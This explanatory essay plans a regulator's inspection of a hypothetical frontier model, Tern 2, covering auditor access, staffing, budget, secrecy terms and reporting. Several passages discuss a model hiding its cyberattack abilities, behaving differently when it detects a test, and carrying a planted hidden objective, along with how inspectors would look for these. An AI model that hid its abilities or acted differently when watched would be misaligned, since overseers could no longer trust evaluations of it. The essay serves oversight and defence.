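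Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* gives the reason for the interviews. In it, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to people above all, and that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. If Alder sends thousands of files but keeps postponing the interviews, the auditors still lack the access they need.

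A contract can also provide less access than a company promised. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but objected that they did not give the employee-level access the company's chief executive had pledged in September.

### Alder's objections

Alder has good reasons to worry about security. A dishonest inspector could plan a real cyberattack using a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. An inspector who works for several developers may also carry know-how between them without meaning to.

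Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can keep the weights on their own servers, give inspectors accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what the job requires, and record every action. These are sensible protections against theft and misuse, and other industries already use them. They do less to prevent the transfer of know-how, because inspectors will still remember what they learned.

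Alder also complains that the inspection will take up its engineers' time and may delay the release. The paper suggests a single contact person and standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate everything from the beginning. It also notes that companies often volunteer for assessments the law does not require, which suggests they find the burden acceptable. That argument is less convincing when a regulator imposes the inspection, with a longer schedule and deeper access than the company would have offered.

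### The team

Three people carried out the OpenAI investigation, and the UK teams had three or four. For Tern 2 the regulator appoints six:

- two engineers who can run and train large models
- one specialist in reading activations
- two cyberattack specialists, who write the tasks and the worked examples
- a lead inspector with a background in statistics.

The team size of six is a guess. Chiodo would want an audit team to match the developer's roles one for one, because otherwise nobody can check the work done in the roles the team lacks. Six people can match the roles involved in one narrow question, but not those involved in everything Alder does.

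The regulator can send inspectors for a fixed period or embed them in the company for longer. Embedded evaluators learn how the company really works and can see problems that arise during development. But they also make friends there, which can make criticism harder. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law quoted by Krywko, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." A fixed visit is enough for Tern 2 because the question concerns one model.

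Payment also affects independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out ownership by the developer, other significant business with it, and payment that depends on the findings. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, took no payment for a pilot audit at Google DeepMind. Unpaid audits avoid an obvious conflict of interest but depend on donors, so the regulator itself pays the Tern 2 team.

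Rules about money can still miss other ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complains that the forum's separate standard for evaluators overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who receives a job offer from the developer during the evaluation and worries that the developer would withdraw it after a critical report. The regulator requires the Tern 2 team to report any such approach the same day, and replaces anyone who wants to pursue it.

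### Weeks and computing budget

External evaluators have often had very little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest assessments in their survey exceed 20 working days. The regulator chooses 20 days, which gives six people 960 person-hours to inspect one model. The UK testers had a quarter of that time in the main exercise to test five models. Even this may not be enough, since nobody knows how quickly the returns from extra time diminish.

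| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Confirm that the model is the one Alder plans to release, and repeat a test with a known result |
| 4–8 | Test Tern 2 with and without its filters and refusals |
| 9–13 | Train Tern 2 and Tern 1 on worked examples, and test both again |
| 14–16 | Search for a hidden objective |
| 17–20 | Follow unplanned leads |

Alder would prefer a shorter inspection, or one that starts before the model is finished. Starting early reduces the delay and can catch problems that a final test would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have prevented the breach at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound. However, a result from an unfinished version may not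 hold for the released one, so the regulator lets the team set up its tools on an earlier version but starts the 20 days when it receives the final one.

If the team has no working connection by the third day, the inspection is already at risk of running late. The regulator stops counting inspection days until Alder has delivered everything, so that the team doesn't lose time as California's voting machine reviewers did.

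The main computing cost comes from running the model. The inspectors prepare 200 tasks and run each one ten times in each of five set-ups: Tern 2 as Alder plans to release it, Tern 2 without filters and refusals, Tern 2 after further training, and Tern 1 before and after the same training. At a guessed price of $10 each, the 10,000 attempts cost $100,000, and the regulator doubles the budget to allow for failed runs and new leads.

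The number of tasks also limits how precise the answer can be. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind that matters, and Tern 2 solves about half of them, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07

The true figure could therefore be about 7 percentage points higher or lower. Repeating the same tasks cannot remove that uncertainty, because it comes from which tasks the inspectors chose. They would need about 400 tasks to reduce the margin to 5 points.

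Reading activations also costs more than it seems. Anthropic's method writes hundreds of words or parts of words to describe a single position in a text. At 300 per position, it would write 3 million for a transcript of 10,000 positions, so the inspectors should use it only on passages that look suspicious. If they drop repeat runs or the comparison with Tern 1 to save money, the budget is too small to answer the question.

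### Secrecy terms

The inspectors could work in a room at Alder's offices, connect remotely through an interface, or use a secure enclave. The enclave protects both sides best in principle, and AVERI used one in its pilot audit. But Tern 2's inspectors have to train the model and devise new tests as they go, so the regulator chooses Alder's offices. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the inspectors sign terms like those courts impose on experts.

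The cyberattack tasks need protection too. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no way to prove that a company is not logging them, so the regulator assumes that Alder may have seen every task the inspectors use, and keeps another 200 in reserve for the next model. If Alder asks to see the tasks beforehand, perhaps to check that they work on its systems, the regulator should be suspicious, because the inspectors can do that check with harmless sample tasks.

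### Running and reading the tests

The inspectors first repeat Alder's own test and should get a score close to 31%. If they don't, they may have the wrong version or a different set-up, and need to find out which before going on.

They then remove the filters and the training to refuse requests, because a refusal can look like inability. Next, they train Tern 2 on one worked example of each kind of task and test it again on tasks that it has not seen. They do the same with Tern 1, whose result helps to show how much ordinary improvement such training causes. The results could turn out in several ways:

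- Tern 2 still solves about 31%. This supports Alder's figure, although the training may have failed to unlock the ability.
- Tern 2 rises to 60% and Tern 1 stays near 34%. Alder must add the safeguards, and concealment becomes a serious possibility.
- Both models rise to about 60%. Alder must still add the safeguards, but the original test probably understated what both models could do.
- Tern 2 rises to 47%. This is too close to the threshold to decide, so the inspectors need more tasks.

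The inspectors also have to allow for Tern 2 recognising a test. Krywko describes research by the nonprofit Transluce, which gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The inspectors should therefore run some tasks from accounts that look like ordinary customers'. If those results differ greatly from the others, the main figures describe only how Tern 2 behaves when it thinks an inspector is present.

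The three-day search for a hidden objective starts with varied prompts and searches of the training data, which have the best record for the effort they take. The specialist then examines activations where something looks odd. Even the best methods often fail on models with planted behaviours, so finding nothing in three days would be only weak evidence that Tern 2 has no hidden objective.

### The report and the right to publish

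The report has to connect the inspectors' access to a conclusion, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) implies. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what an evaluation measured and which claims the measurement supports. The inspectors could defend "After training on one example of each kind, this version solved 33% of 200 tasks, with a margin of 7 points," but not "Tern 2 has no dangerous cyberattack skills." They also list Alder's claims that they could not check and record any disagreement within the team. If the summary overstates the certainty of the detailed findings, as happened with Toyota, the inspectors should refuse to sign it.

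It is harder to settle who controls publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has offered evaluators more freedom than OpenAI gave its outside investigators. Under his proposal, the company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to remove material defeats the purpose, while Edwards expects the choices about what to remove to be political and commercial.

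Chiodo's position goes too far for a report on cyberattacks, since a full description of Tern 2's successful methods could help attackers. Alder should get ten working days to propose cuts, but the regulator should make the final decision. The ten-day limit is a guess. The public version states how much was cut from each part and why, and the inspectors may also publish a list of the access Alder refused. If Alder's proposed cuts remove mostly conclusions and few technical details, it is trying to edit the findings.

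### Where the comparison with ordinary software breaks down

A slot machine examiner can compare the machine's program with a written payout calculation, and an aviation auditor can trace each line of code to a requirement. Tern 2 has no such specification. Developers may publish principles for how their models should behave, but a principle such as "do not help criminals" does not specify how the model should respond to each of millions of possible requests. The regulator could set a pass mark for Tern 2 only because Alder's plan already contained one, and that mark, 50%, may be wrong.

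The inspectors also cannot work out Tern 2's behaviour by reading its source code. When Barr's team suspected a fault in Toyota's software, it could identify the variable and trace the consequences. Activations and machine-written descriptions give weaker evidence than source code does, and the inspectors may never learn why a score rose after training. But they can run thousands of copies at once, repeat a test exactly, as often as they like, and train a copy to see what it can do, all of which would be very hard with a car.

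Updates are also a problem, because inspectors may spend a month on a model that Alder replaces the next month. A short AL1 check could cover minor updates, but further training that might affect programming or cyberattack skills would require a new inspection.

Few people are qualified to do this work, and Krywko reports that there is still no standard for a rigorous AI audit. AI investigators could take over some of the routine testing. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator 16 times on each model with each tool, which would have been very expensive with human experts. But a regulator would have to check who built such an investigator and how often it misses planted faults. Using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to inspect another Anthropic model, for example, would raise the same questions of independence as hiring an Anthropic employee to do it.
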